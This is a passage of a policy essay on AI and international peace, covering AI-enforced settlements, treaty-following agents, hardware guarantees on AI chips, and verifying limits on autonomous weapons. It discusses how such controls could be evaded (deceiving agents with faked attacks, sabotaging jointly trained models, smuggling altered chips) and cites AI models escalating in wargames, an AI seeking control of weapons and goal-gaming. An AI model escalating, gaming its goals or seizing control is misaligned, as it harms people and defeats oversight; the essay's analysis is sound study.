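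In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, John Draper (2020) tries to revive the ambition of 1946 with superintelligence in mind. He proposes a treaty under which all states would formally end the practice of declaring war, settle existing wars and cold wars, and try to end civil wars. The treaty, which Draper later developed with Elias Carayannis, is also meant to prevent a pre-emptive attack on a state about to build a superintelligence. It would forbid the superintelligence to wage war for its owner or for itself. Draper hoped that a breakthrough in fusion energy, expected between 2025 and 2035, would give governments an occasion to sign, as fission had in 1946. But a superintelligence that wanted to dominate the world would have no reason to obey a treaty unless its builders had made it do so.

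### AI as the enforcer

The Greek historian Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens, which is an example of the commitment problem. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI could help states solve this problem, and by 2026 his suggestion had become a fuller argument.

Suppose A and B each hand control of their border robots to an AI system that drives back any force crossing the border, whoever sent it, and neither government can change the system's rules alone. A parliament can reverse its decisions and a new ruler can abandon a treaty, but software can keep following the same rules for as long as it runs. If B knows what the software will do, A can now make a promise that it will still have to keep after it becomes stronger.

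This works only if AI systems can devise a settlement and people trust them enough to accept it. The two sides can settle even if their aims conflict. If they drew lots for a holy city, for instance, the AI system could make the loser hand it over. The method fails only if each side values harm to the other as an end in itself, because the damage done by war then no longer gives both sides a reason to avoid it.

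Leaders could shift their trust from generals to machines gradually, because AI systems would already be running much of their armies and economies by the time they considered such a deal. Those systems would explain why the deal was better than war. This prediction is plausible but worrying, because the system recommending the settlement might be the one that would gain control of the weapons, so a sensible leader would want advice from someone with less at stake.

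Supporters of the idea expect small agreements to grow. Two states might start with one border and, if the system worked, add their missiles and navies later. Supporters argue that everyone would eventually prefer to give up armed force permanently, because otherwise someone might challenge the balance again. But a state that expects to become stronger may do better by waiting. Partial agreements also bring back the difficulty of 1961, because every weapon that comes under the system's control makes a hidden one more useful.

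### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more modest plan leaves each state in charge of its own machines. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that obey their state's instructions except where doing so would break a named treaty. Governments would first agree on a text and certify one version of it. Developers would then train each state's agents to treat that text as a limit on the goals they accept and the actions they take. An agent managing supplies for A's army would carry out its normal work but refuse an order to move fuel for an invasion of B.

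The training would build on methods that AI companies already use to make models follow a written constitution or specification. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* similarly recommends that developers of military AI in general build international law into a system from the start, and stop work on any system that they cannot make comply.

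An AI agent has to interpret a treaty before it can obey it. *Treaty-Following AI* offers two ways to do this, which can be combined. The agent could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty's words in good faith, by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the treaty could contain its own rules of interpretation and set up a court or arbitrators to settle hard cases.

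The second method seems necessary for a ban on invasion. Suppose A orders its robots onto a reef that B also claims. A's agents, trained on A's legal records, may conclude that the reef is A's and that no invasion has occurred. B's agents may conclude the opposite and fire in self-defence. Both would be following the treaty as they read it. A certified map of the line of control would prevent this dispute, and arbitrators could keep the agents' interpretations from diverging on other questions.

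False information would be harder to deal with. On the night before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS men posing as Poles attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz. A government could similarly deceive its own agents with images of an enemy attack that never happened. An agent allowed to fight in self-defence would therefore need evidence that its own government could not easily fake, such as data from sensors run jointly with the other side.

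*Treaty-Following AI* proposes extending the existing rules on state responsibility, so that if a treaty-following agent broke the treaty anyway, the state that deployed it would be responsible. The paper argues that giving the agents legal personality would be unnecessary and might do harm. This seems right, because a state that is responsible for its agents has a reason to test them, and nobody can fine or embargo software. The proposal leaves private companies' agents for later work, which is a large gap if a government can hire a company to do what its own agents refuse to do.

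### Rules built into chips

B would still have to trust A not to retrain its agents secretly or replace them. One answer is to build the rules into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each powerful AI chip, inside a sealed case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the AI chip had done and stop the chip from breaking the agreed rules.

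States would first have to trust the design. Existing security chips are a poor starting point because their makers built them quickly for commercial customers, and people have long suspected that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate, each bloc could build its own guard processor to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A hidden flaw in one would then be useless unless the other had it too. States would also have to trust the physical case around the chips, so each bloc could build the case for the other's chips.

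They also have to trust the factories. Inspectors from each bloc would be present at every plant, and an independent body would test each guard processor and take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, taking devices apart would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but with 100 altered devices the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. Other checks would improve the chance of detection, but a cheat may not need many devices. Training a large forbidden model takes a great many chips, whereas stealing a powerful model from a protected data centre might take only one compromised device.

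The scheme would work better for data centres than for weapons on the battlefield. It covers the most powerful AI chips and allows small amounts of computing power to go uncontrolled. A drone that can recognise a tank needs only a small, cheap processor. Hardware rules might stop a large model from planning A's campaign or coordinating A's robots, but they would not stop the individual robots from crossing the border.

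### Finding out who would win

AI might also reduce the other cause of war, private information. In the earlier example, B could not tell whether A was strong or weak. Its best choice was a low offer, which gave it an average of 65 and carried a 30 per cent risk of war. Suppose both sides let a jointly tested AI system examine A's secret weapons and report only whether A is strong or weak. B can then offer 50 to a strong A and 20 to a weak one. This leaves B with an average of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71, and there is no war. B's gain of 6 equals the 20 that the two sides together would lose by fighting, multiplied by the 30 per cent chance of war.

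In these numbers B gets the whole gain, so it would have to share some to give a strong A a reason to take part. A weak A would prefer no examination if it thought its bluff might work, but B could infer from a refusal that A was weak. A might also falsify its records, or fear that the system would leak the design of its weapons. The two governments could reduce the risk of a leak by running the system on an isolated computer and destroying the computer afterwards.

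The system would also have to predict wars well. The Belfer Center discusses hypothetical systems that could forecast the outcome of military engagements very precisely. Even a less accurate forecast could help prevent wars caused by disagreement about the odds, if both sides believed it. But a shared forecast would not solve the commitment problem. If A and B agree exactly on how much stronger A will be in five years, B may have a better reason to attack now.

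### Checking and repairing the enforcer

B needs to know which model A's weapons are running, and that A has no other weapons in reserve. Sealed chips could show which model a registered weapon is running, but not whether A has unregistered ones. Even with a correct copy of the model, B could not be sure how the weapons would behave, because researchers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set by training. If A and B instead trained a new model together, one might sabotage it in a way the other could not detect.

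The first example partly supports the usual reply that an agreement doesn't need perfect verification. B is sure to prefer war now only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.2, which leaves room for a good deal of cheating. But if robots do the fighting and each side would lose only 2 by going to war, that threshold falls to 0.04. Automation may provide better inspectors and also make small violations more dangerous.

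Errors would also be hard to correct. Suppose the system at the border mistakes a convoy of relief trucks for an invasion and destroys it. If A can correct the fault alone, A can also switch off the rule that restrains A. If both states must agree, the side that benefits from the fault can refuse to repair it. If nobody can change the system, the fault is permanent. Aarne and Petrie outline a scheme in which rules for AI chips expire unless the approving states renew them, and a basic set of rules then applies. This would force governments to review mistakes regularly, but each renewal would also be an opportunity for blackmail.

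If either side could halt the system as an emergency safeguard, A could do so on the morning of its invasion. Each state would therefore have to be free to defend its own side of the line during a halt, and keep its own forces ready to do so. The system could then only supplement ordinary defences, and much of the hoped-for saving on armies would disappear.

A single flaw could also affect every weapon under the system's control at once. Clark and Sohn's plan would spread soldiers among nations and bases so that no group could seize the whole force. The nearest machine equivalent would be to require several models, built separately by different blocs, to agree before any attack. This would protect against one faulty model, but less well against a mistake that all the models learned from similar data.

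### Who signs, and for how long

Leaders might bargain only for themselves. If a country's AI systems obey its ruler rather than its laws, the ruler can trade away other people's rights for a guarantee of staying in power. Great powers can also agree at the expense of smaller states. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other and, in a secret protocol, divided eastern Europe between them, a bargain that a perfect enforcer would have made last.

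The people most at risk would need a part in the decision. Parliaments could vote on the treaty, and smaller states could have a say in any change to the rules. The treaty could also forbid the enforcer to act against a country's own citizens. But leaders who already command automated armies may not need anyone's consent, because they no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire. These protections would therefore have to be in place before such armies exist.

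Even an honest settlement would preserve the distribution of power on the day of signing. In the first example, A can expect at most 70 of the province now, but at least 80 once its chance of winning has risen. A permanent agreement signed now would deny A that gain, while one signed later would make B's loss permanent. A rising state may therefore refuse to sign, as Stalin did in 1946. It might accept if it thought its rival would otherwise attack at once, since war would be worth only 50 to A, less than a settlement that gave it 65.

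States may be even less willing to freeze their relative positions in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more bombs add little once a state can strike back after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The settlement might also outlast the reasons for it. Past empires declined or lost wars, but an AI system with all the weapons would have no rivals and would not age. If it enforced an unjust border or protected a cruel government, nobody could remove the system by force.

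Supporters reply that a settlement over weapons can leave states free to compete in trade, culture and politics. That would be close to the original idea of peaceful coexistence, in which states compete in everything except war. A treaty could also expire after thirty years, or let voters in a disputed province choose again each generation. But these provisions weaken the guarantee. A state that expects to lose when the treaty expires has a reason to fight beforehand, so the parties would have to accept some insecurity in exchange for the chance to correct a bad settlement.

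### War before a deal

AI systems good enough to enforce a settlement may arrive when the balance of power is shifting very quickly. Critics of AI enforcement think that states will then find the risk of losing intolerable and attack before anyone can negotiate. Supporters answer that higher stakes also make states more willing to bargain, and that a state falling behind would want to bargain while it could still threaten its rivals. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether states can negotiate a settlement before one of them becomes unbeatable.

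The years after 1945 are the closest precedent, and neither prediction came true. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the bomb made governments take radical proposals seriously, but the proposals failed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly either. Instead, the two countries entered an arms race, and the number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. One case cannot show what would happen with AI, but it suggests that failure to reach a grand settlement need not lead immediately to war.

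### How far to trust AI agents

An automated enforcer has to behave well in a crisis, when its information is poor and someone is trying to deceive it. The Belfer Center cites a 2024 Stanford wargaming exercise in which language models without human supervision escalated unpredictably. It also warns that AI systems can fail when the real world differs from their training data, and that they may satisfy the wording of a goal while missing its purpose. For example, an enforcer told to minimise border crossings might close the border to refugees. The models in the exercise are now old and the crises were invented, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But an enforcer would have to be far more reliable than "usually sensible", because it would control every army at once.

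The United States used Maven to recommend targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which supports the prediction that leaders will come to rely on military AI. But they may rely on it because it is fast, before anyone has shown that it is trustworthy.

A shared enforcer could do much more harm by failing than a treaty-following robot could. If the robot wrongly obeys an order to invade, the victim is no worse off than if an ordinary robot had invaded, provided the victim has kept its own defences. If the enforcer wrongly concludes that an invasion has begun, it may start a war. States could therefore require automated agents to refuse orders that break a treaty long before allowing any of them to punish violations.

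## Allowing lesser conflict: which kinds, and where the line would run

Governments have to decide what a treaty forbids before anyone can build a robot that refuses to break it. The simplest treaty would forbid every hostile act, but it would be hard to enforce because it would ban spying, which helps states find hidden weapons, and embargoes, which help them punish conquerors.

Rivals also need some way to press their interests. Suppose A and B both claim a fishing ground, and B does not know whether it is worth 8 to A or only 2. Each side would lose 10 in a war, so B would not believe a threat to fight over the ground. But A can stop buying B's steel, at a loss to itself of 3. If the ground were worth only 2 to A, the boycott would leave A worse off even if B gave way, so B can infer that the ground is worth 8 to A. B may then offer a share without anyone having died.

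The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that war survives because nothing has replaced it as the "final arbiter" between states. The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, replies that wars are only occasional, so other means must settle most disputes. States would have to give up less under a peace that left those means in place than under one that banned them. But a state that can hurt its neighbour with little loss to itself may do so more often, so it matters which means are tolerated.

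### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, how enemies who can barely talk to each other may still limit a war. Each has to guess which limit the other will keep, so both look for one that stands out. Schelling concluded that such a limit must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

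Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Both could understand "no gas" without explanation. If the rule had allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, each government would have had to guess which version its enemy had in mind, even though such a rule might have been fairer to one side or the other. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. This fits Schelling's view that fear of retaliation in kind upheld the rule.

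The Korean War of 1950–53 had similar limits. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and the United States used no nuclear weapons. China did not attack American bases in Japan. In passages from his later book *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asks why a side allowed ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven. If it could use them on one bridge, it would soon find a second target almost as tempting. The Yalu was easy to recognise as a limit because it was both a river and a border.

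Such limits can be arbitrary or unfair, but states keep them because, if they break one, they may not find another in time to stop the war from growing. A limited war can still be deadly. The fighting in Korea killed more than two million people, most of them Koreans, while the limit at the Yalu protected Chinese cities.

Schelling also thought that governments could send fairly clear messages through force, and this part of his theory has aged badly. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) objects that an American planner might destroy a quarter of Hanoi to show both power and restraint, but the North Vietnamese need not interpret it that way. This objection is weaker against his argument about boundaries, because an enemy can see that aircraft have stopped at a river without working out what the bombing was meant to express.

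For automated weapons, "no armed machines across the line" is a limit of the kind Schelling had in mind, unlike "no more than fifty", because nobody could say why the fifty-first machine should start a war.

### Trade, technology and sanctions

Almost everyone who favours coexistence would permit rivalry in trade and technology. No general rule of international law obliges states to trade with one another. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted limits on tariffs and subsidies, with an exception for essential security interests. It is harder to say how far a state may go in cutting off trade to hurt another state.

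Mark Leonard, the director of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), thinks such measures have become the usual way for powerful states to fight. His ECFR essay *Connectivity wars* opens with Turkey shooting down a Russian jet in November 2015. Russian commentators compared the incident to the assassination that set off the First World War, but Vladimir Putin responded by banning Turkish fruit and vegetables, charter flights and package holidays.

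Leonard considers sanctions far better than war, but fears that states will protect themselves by cutting the ties that made them richer. His book *The Age of Unpeace* (2021) ends with a manifesto for "disarming connectivity". He wants Europeans to lead in writing "rules of engagement for economic warfare", modelled on the conventions that govern conduct in ordinary wars. The comparison is useful because those conventions protect particular people and things even while the fighting continues. Sanctions already have one such rule, since the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in 2022.

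Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, made more specific proposals in Diplomatic Courier's *Economic Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. He called for talks on "economic arms control". Governments could freeze the foreign assets of an aggressor's elite with little international agreement. They would need much wider agreement to attack the aggressor's currency or banking system, because such attacks hurt innocent people and may turn middle-class reformers into angry nationalists. That agreement would have to be voluntary, so a powerful state could not obtain it by threatening sanctions against those who refused.

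Rajan's scheme would restrain the United States more than any other country, since so much of the world's finance runs through dollars. It would also help an aggressor with many friends. Large economies such as China and India did not join the sanctions on Russia, and a strict requirement for consensus would have let them block the strongest measures. A coexistence treaty could avoid this by requiring less agreement for sanctions on a state that had sent forces across a border.

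Governments also need to agree on when sanctions end. In The Japan Times (2022), the economist Kaushik Basu urged Washington to tell Russians it would help restore their economy once Putin and his circle had gone. That might encourage opposition inside Russia, but it gives Putin no reason to withdraw. Sanctions that end when the troops withdraw suit coexistence better, because they leave the regime in place.

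Many developing countries think sanctions without UN approval are already illegal. They cite a 1970 General Assembly declaration against using economic measures to force a state to give up its sovereign rights. Western governments disagree, and the International Court of Justice's ruling on American measures against Nicaragua favours them. A new treaty would probably have to leave this dispute open and protect a few things by name, such as food, medicine and the spare parts that keep airliners safe.

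### Espionage

No treaty bans spying in peacetime, though almost every state punishes the foreign spies it catches. Supporters of arms control have a reason to tolerate spying, since a state that can see that its neighbour is not mobilising has less cause to mobilise first. In their 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to watch the other.

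In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. Spying for national security remained acceptable. This distinction is hard to apply, because a stolen design for a chip or a drone motor is useful to both an army and a company, and the victim can rarely prove why the thief wanted it.

Hacking also makes it harder to separate spying from preparing an attack, because an intruder who can read a power station's control system may be able to shut it down as well. A treaty could therefore allow spying in ministries and army headquarters but forbid any intrusion, whatever its purpose, into the systems that run power, water or hospitals. Spies would lose little, since those systems hold few valuable secrets.

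### Cyber operations

The strongest case for tolerating cyber operations rests on the idea of agreed competition. The strategist Herman Kahn used the term "agreed battle" for a fight in which both sides accept limits without necessarily saying so. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, apply this idea to rival states' hackers. They argue that states have tacitly accepted a limit just below operations that would do as much damage as an armed attack, but still have to work out what is acceptable beneath it by competing. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, treats this competition as a way of developing norms.

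Their explanation depends on how networks are built. Borders keep armies apart, so a state can hold its forces in reserve and threaten to use them, but computer networks connect rivals constantly, so a state can gain a little each day through theft or disruption without risking war. An article in War on the Rocks calls this competition less expensive and risky "in every way" than armed conflict. Others in the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, including the political scientist Jon Lindsay, see it as a contest between intelligence services, which would mean that only the tools are new.

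Fischerkeller and Harknett point out several ways the arrangement could fail. States may try to make very disruptive operations seem normal, or may misjudge what a rival will accept. A state that keeps losing may also decide to fight before it becomes weaker, even if every operation stays below the limit. In the example of the disputed province, B is sure to prefer war if A's chance of winning rises by more than 0.2. Twenty-one thefts of military technology that each added 0.01 would be enough, though no single theft would be worth a war. A treaty would need to address this cumulative effect, perhaps by letting the victim impose heavier sanctions for a long campaign than for one intrusion.

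The two authors do not think agreed competition extends to land, sea or air, where rivals meet only occasionally and states gain by threatening to escalate. They also distinguish it from the "grey zone", a looser term for hostile acts between peace and declared war. Writers on the grey zone count the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965–66, which involved more than 40,000 troops, as an example. Anyone who wanted to permit small robot raids would need a different argument from the one for cyber operations.

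In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public if doing so would break their obligations under international law. Under others, they should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Because the infrastructure norm covers only damage that would already break international law, it settles little where states disagree about the law.

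The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, tries to say what that law is. Under the manual's main test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Its second edition, published in 2017, suggests eight factors that states are likely to consider:

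- severity, meaning how much injury or damage the operation caused;
- immediacy, or how quickly the effects followed;
- directness, or how closely the operation and its effects are connected;
- invasiveness, or how far it penetrated protected systems;
- how easily anyone can measure the effects;
- whether it had a military character;
- how far a state was involved;
- whether the law generally allows acts of that type, as it does propaganda and espionage.

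Severity matters most in deciding whether an operation counts as force. An operation that kills people or wrecks machinery usually will, while one that causes only inconvenience will not. The experts found it harder to classify operations that disable a system without damaging it.

The upper limit of lesser conflict is uncertain, as Stuxnet shows. This malware destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges before it was discovered in 2010. The *War on the Rocks* article attributes the attack to the United States and Israel and lists it among its examples of competition short of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that it was a use of force, and some thought it was an armed attack. Iran did not go to war over it, but a treaty should not depend on the next victim reacting the same way. "No physical damage" would be a clearer limit than "less damage than an armed attack",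 though a treaty would need a separate rule for operations that harm people by shutting something down.

### Support for proxies

President Ronald Reagan told Congress in 1985 that American support for "freedom fighters" was self-defence. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument the following year in the Nicaragua case. Arming another state's rebels remains illegal, but states do it because it lets them pressure a rival without using their own troops.

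In the early 1950s, the United States sent the French army in Indochina equipment but not people, which Schelling saw as a recognisable limit. Sending a few troops would have raised the question of how many more would follow. This limit loses much of its meaning if the equipment can fight on its own. A state that gives rebels a hundred autonomous drones has sent something close to a small air force. A treaty could count a weapon as part of the supplier's own forces if the supplier can still steer it, update it or switch it off, but that would not cover a drone that works without the supplier's further help.

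Proxy wars are the hardest kind of lesser conflict to justify allowing. Most of the people killed are from the country where the war is fought, and they usually had no say in the rivals' bargain. A state that arms rebels may also lose control of them. A coexistence treaty that permitted proxy wars would protect its members from invasion by moving their wars to someone else's territory.

### Battles between machines

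If states must fight, losing robots is better than losing people. John Canning, an engineer who worked for the US Navy, proposed in the 2000s that machines should target other machines and leave people to target people. Rivals could take this further and agree to settle a dispute by a battle between robots in an empty stretch of sea or desert. This humanitarian argument deserves a serious answer, because most soldiers killed in war had little part in causing it, and many were conscripts.

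The legal ban on force covers robots as well as soldiers, though it is less clear whether it covers a contest that both states freely agreed to. Without prior agreement, the winner could not secure a valid settlement, because a treaty imposed by unlawful force does not bind the loser.

The Yale law professor Paul Kahn (2002) argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* that a state that tries hard to protect its own soldiers may lose its right to kill the other side's. In Kahn's view, soldiers may kill each other because each is a threat to the other, so even an enemy conscript who has done nothing wrong can be a legitimate target. If one army fights only by remote control, its enemy's soldiers no longer threaten it, and the usual justification for killing them disappears. Its use of force should then be more like policing, which is supposed to fall only on the guilty.

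Many philosophers reject this. Snipers and bomber crews have long killed people who could not hit back, and a defender does not obviously need to take risks to earn the right to repel an invasion. Bradley Strawser (2010) argues that a state fighting for a just cause should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary danger. A battle in which only machines fight avoids Kahn's problem only while both sides still have machines. Once B's last robot is gone, A's robots face people who cannot threaten anyone in A's army.

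Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that wars will remain bloodless. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". He sees many wars as contests over who will bear more loss for longer. He also expects people to stay near the front, because they can control robots more reliably over short distances. Richard Gatling hoped that his rapid-firing gun would reduce the number of soldiers in battle, but its successors helped kill soldiers on a huge scale in the First World War. The comparison is imperfect, since machine guns still needed people to fire them.

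Gartzke explains why the loser of a battle between robots might not accept the result. The battle shows whose robots are better but little about how much either side cares about the dispute, since neither has risked what it values most. The loser can refuse to give way and build more robots.

Suppose A and B send robots to fight over the province, which is worth 100 to B, and a new robot army costs 5. B loses the first battle. If B thinks it has a 0.4 chance of winning a rematch, fighting again is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 to it, while accepting defeat is worth nothing. Even if the loss convinces B that its chance is only 0.1, a rematch is worth 5. At those odds, B would accept defeat only if the province were worth less than 50.

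The winner could stop the loser from rebuilding by bombing its robot factories. Gartzke thinks a determined loser could still refuse the winner's demands, and that one side or the other would eventually attack civilians, because such attacks hurt enough to change a government's mind. In 1991, the American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks without persuading Saddam Hussein to withdraw from Kuwait, and then used ground troops to drive his army out.

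Scharre's claim is still a little too strong. Denmark surrendered to Germany in 1940 within hours and with few deaths, because its government could see what would happen if it fought on. Scharre also notes that far weaker countries often give way. The prospect of suffering can end a war before much of it happens. But this means that the loser of a robot battle accepts the result because the winner's robots could go on to attack people, so civilians remain under threat even if no one has been hurt yet.

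A winner can sometimes take the prize without the loser's agreement. If A's robots occupy an uninhabited islet and B cannot remove them, A has the islet. Uninhabited territory is the only kind of prize that machines could take and hold without controlling anybody, but taking it would be a conquest that the treaty was meant to forbid. In an inhabited province, the robots would have to police the population, and the war would no longer be between machines.

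People tried something similar long before robots. According to Herodotus, Sparta and Argos agreed in the sixth century BC to settle a border dispute with a fight between 300 men from each side. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives claimed victory because more of them were alive, and the Spartans because their man had stayed on the field. The two armies then fought a full battle.

Rivals could try to prevent this by giving a third party something valuable that the loser would forfeit if it refused to comply. But states that can bind themselves this way have little need for the battle, because they could go to court, or draw lots weighted by their chances of winning, without losing their robots. A contest might still help if neither side knew whose software was better, which Scharre thinks will be hard to judge without fighting. An exercise with blank ammunition could provide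 much of the same information, though each side would have a reason to hide its best tactics.

Christiano expects AI systems to fight wars on people's behalf, but his forecast does not depend on those wars being harmless. In his interview with Patel, he also expected that states would need international agreements on weapons that make destruction much easier than defence.

### Three hard cases

Five questions can help decide whether a treaty should permit a hostile act. How much does it harm people? Can the state that did it undo the harm? Is there a clear limit that both sides would recognise? Can the victim tell who did it? How likely is it to lead to something worse? The table applies these questions to three cases.

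| Question | Malware that disables hospitals | Ban on chip exports | Uncrewed incursion that kills nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Severe | Mostly economic and delayed | None at first |
| Reversibility | Computers recover, patients may not | High, except for lost time | High if the machines leave |
| Clarity of the limit | High for "no hospitals" | Low for chip performance | High for "no crossing" |
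| Attribution | Slow and often disputed | Immediate | Usually possible from wreckage or tracking |
| Risk of escalation | High if patients die | Low at first, higher if the military balance shifts | High, because it may look like the start of an invasion |
| Judgement | Forbid | Permit, with conditions | Forbid, but limit the response |

The malware is the easiest to judge, because its harm to patients would rule it out even if it passed every other test. The treaty should also cover carelessness. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although its makers do not seem to have aimed at them. Britain and the United States later blamed North Korea, but the American government took seven months to do so publicly. A rule that forbade only deliberate attacks on hospitals would not have covered WannaCry, so states should also have to avoid releasing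 malware that spreads by itself beyond its target.

A chip ban does little immediate harm, and everyone knows who imposed it, but it has no natural limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain thresholds, including one for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections, and a year later the US government changed the rule to cover it. The treaty could permit such bans but require public notice, regular review and exemptions for medical equipment. These conditions would not remove the more serious danger that the state denied the best chips would start a preventive war. The two sides would need to discuss the military balance as well as chips.

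The incursion would be the most acceptable of the three if harm to people were the only test. Restraint can also be easier when the machine a state loses has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace. President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

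Permitting harmless incursions would give up the clearest limit neighbouring states have, which is the border. The victim cannot know at the time whether ten armed machines have come to test its defences or to prepare the way for a thousand, and if ten are allowed, there is no obvious reason to forbid eleven. The treaty should forbid armed machines from crossing the border and let the victim destroy any that do. Their owner would have no right to retaliate, and the victim could not strike the owner's territory unless the incursion amounted to an armed attack.

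## Can limits on automated forces be checked?

B would notice armed machines crossing its border, but it might not know how many more A kept in sheds 80 kilometres back. B would gain little from a ceiling on those machines unless it could check compliance. Checking includes monitoring, which means collecting information about what the parties do, and verification, which means using that information to judge whether a party has kept a particular obligation.

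Inspectors would need to establish four things about A's robots and drones.

| Question | Possible evidence | What could change after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | Declarations, counts at depots | Factories deliver more within days or weeks |
| Where are they? | Satellites, road sensors, visits | Lorries move them within hours |
| What can they do? | Size, engines, weapon mounts, software | Technicians install new software within minutes |
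| Does a person control each attack? | Records of past attacks | An operator switches to another mode at once |

Counting and locating machines resembles older arms control, such as inspecting tanks in Europe and monitoring roads in the Sinai. Small drones are easier to hide than heavy ground robots, but they are still physical objects that inspectors can count.

Software largely determines what a machine can do and whether a person controls it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Armies would probably refuse to let foreigners read the code. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors read the code and found nothing wrong, technicians could upload another version soon afterwards. He concludes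 that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The same difficulty would apply to treaty-following AI.

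Gubrud and Altmann hoped that countries breaking the limits would be caught during development, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing that is hard to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because a country at war can test new software in combat, where one more drone attracts no attention.

### What else inspectors might learn

Inspections that reassure a state that its rival is complying may also help it attack that rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. A state could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so that fear alone cannot explain why agreements are rare. States refuse such access because inspectors would also see where the forces are, how well prepared they are and how to defeat them. An agreement therefore has to reveal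 enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage.

The disputed province shows how hard it can be to do both. Suppose A has accepted the 65–35 split and a ceiling on its robots. If A secretly built enough robots to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, it could expect at least 80. If B discovered the build-up early and went to war at once, A would get only 50. Leaving aside the price of the robots, A gains by cheating unless B has a better than even chance of catching it.

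If the inspectors learn too much about A's forces, B may be tempted to attack. B gets 35 from the split and expects 30 from a war, which it has a 0.4 chance of winning. If the inspectors' maps of A's depots raised that chance above 0.45, B would do better by attacking. The inspections therefore have to catch A's cheating more than half the time while raising B's chance of winning by no more than 0.05. If no set of inspections can do both, the two sides cannot make the agreement, even though both would prefer it to an arms race.

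Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but his government kept obstructing inspectors. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide.

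Coe and Vaynman think that without this conflict, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because UN inspectors had already returned to Iraq and the United States invaded before they finished. The case still shows that a state's refusal to let inspectors into a building is weak evidence of what is inside.

Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Britain could accept limits on battleships because spies and newspapers would report a new ship long before it was ready. No such evidence was available for aircraft or conscripts, and the great powers never agreed to limit either.

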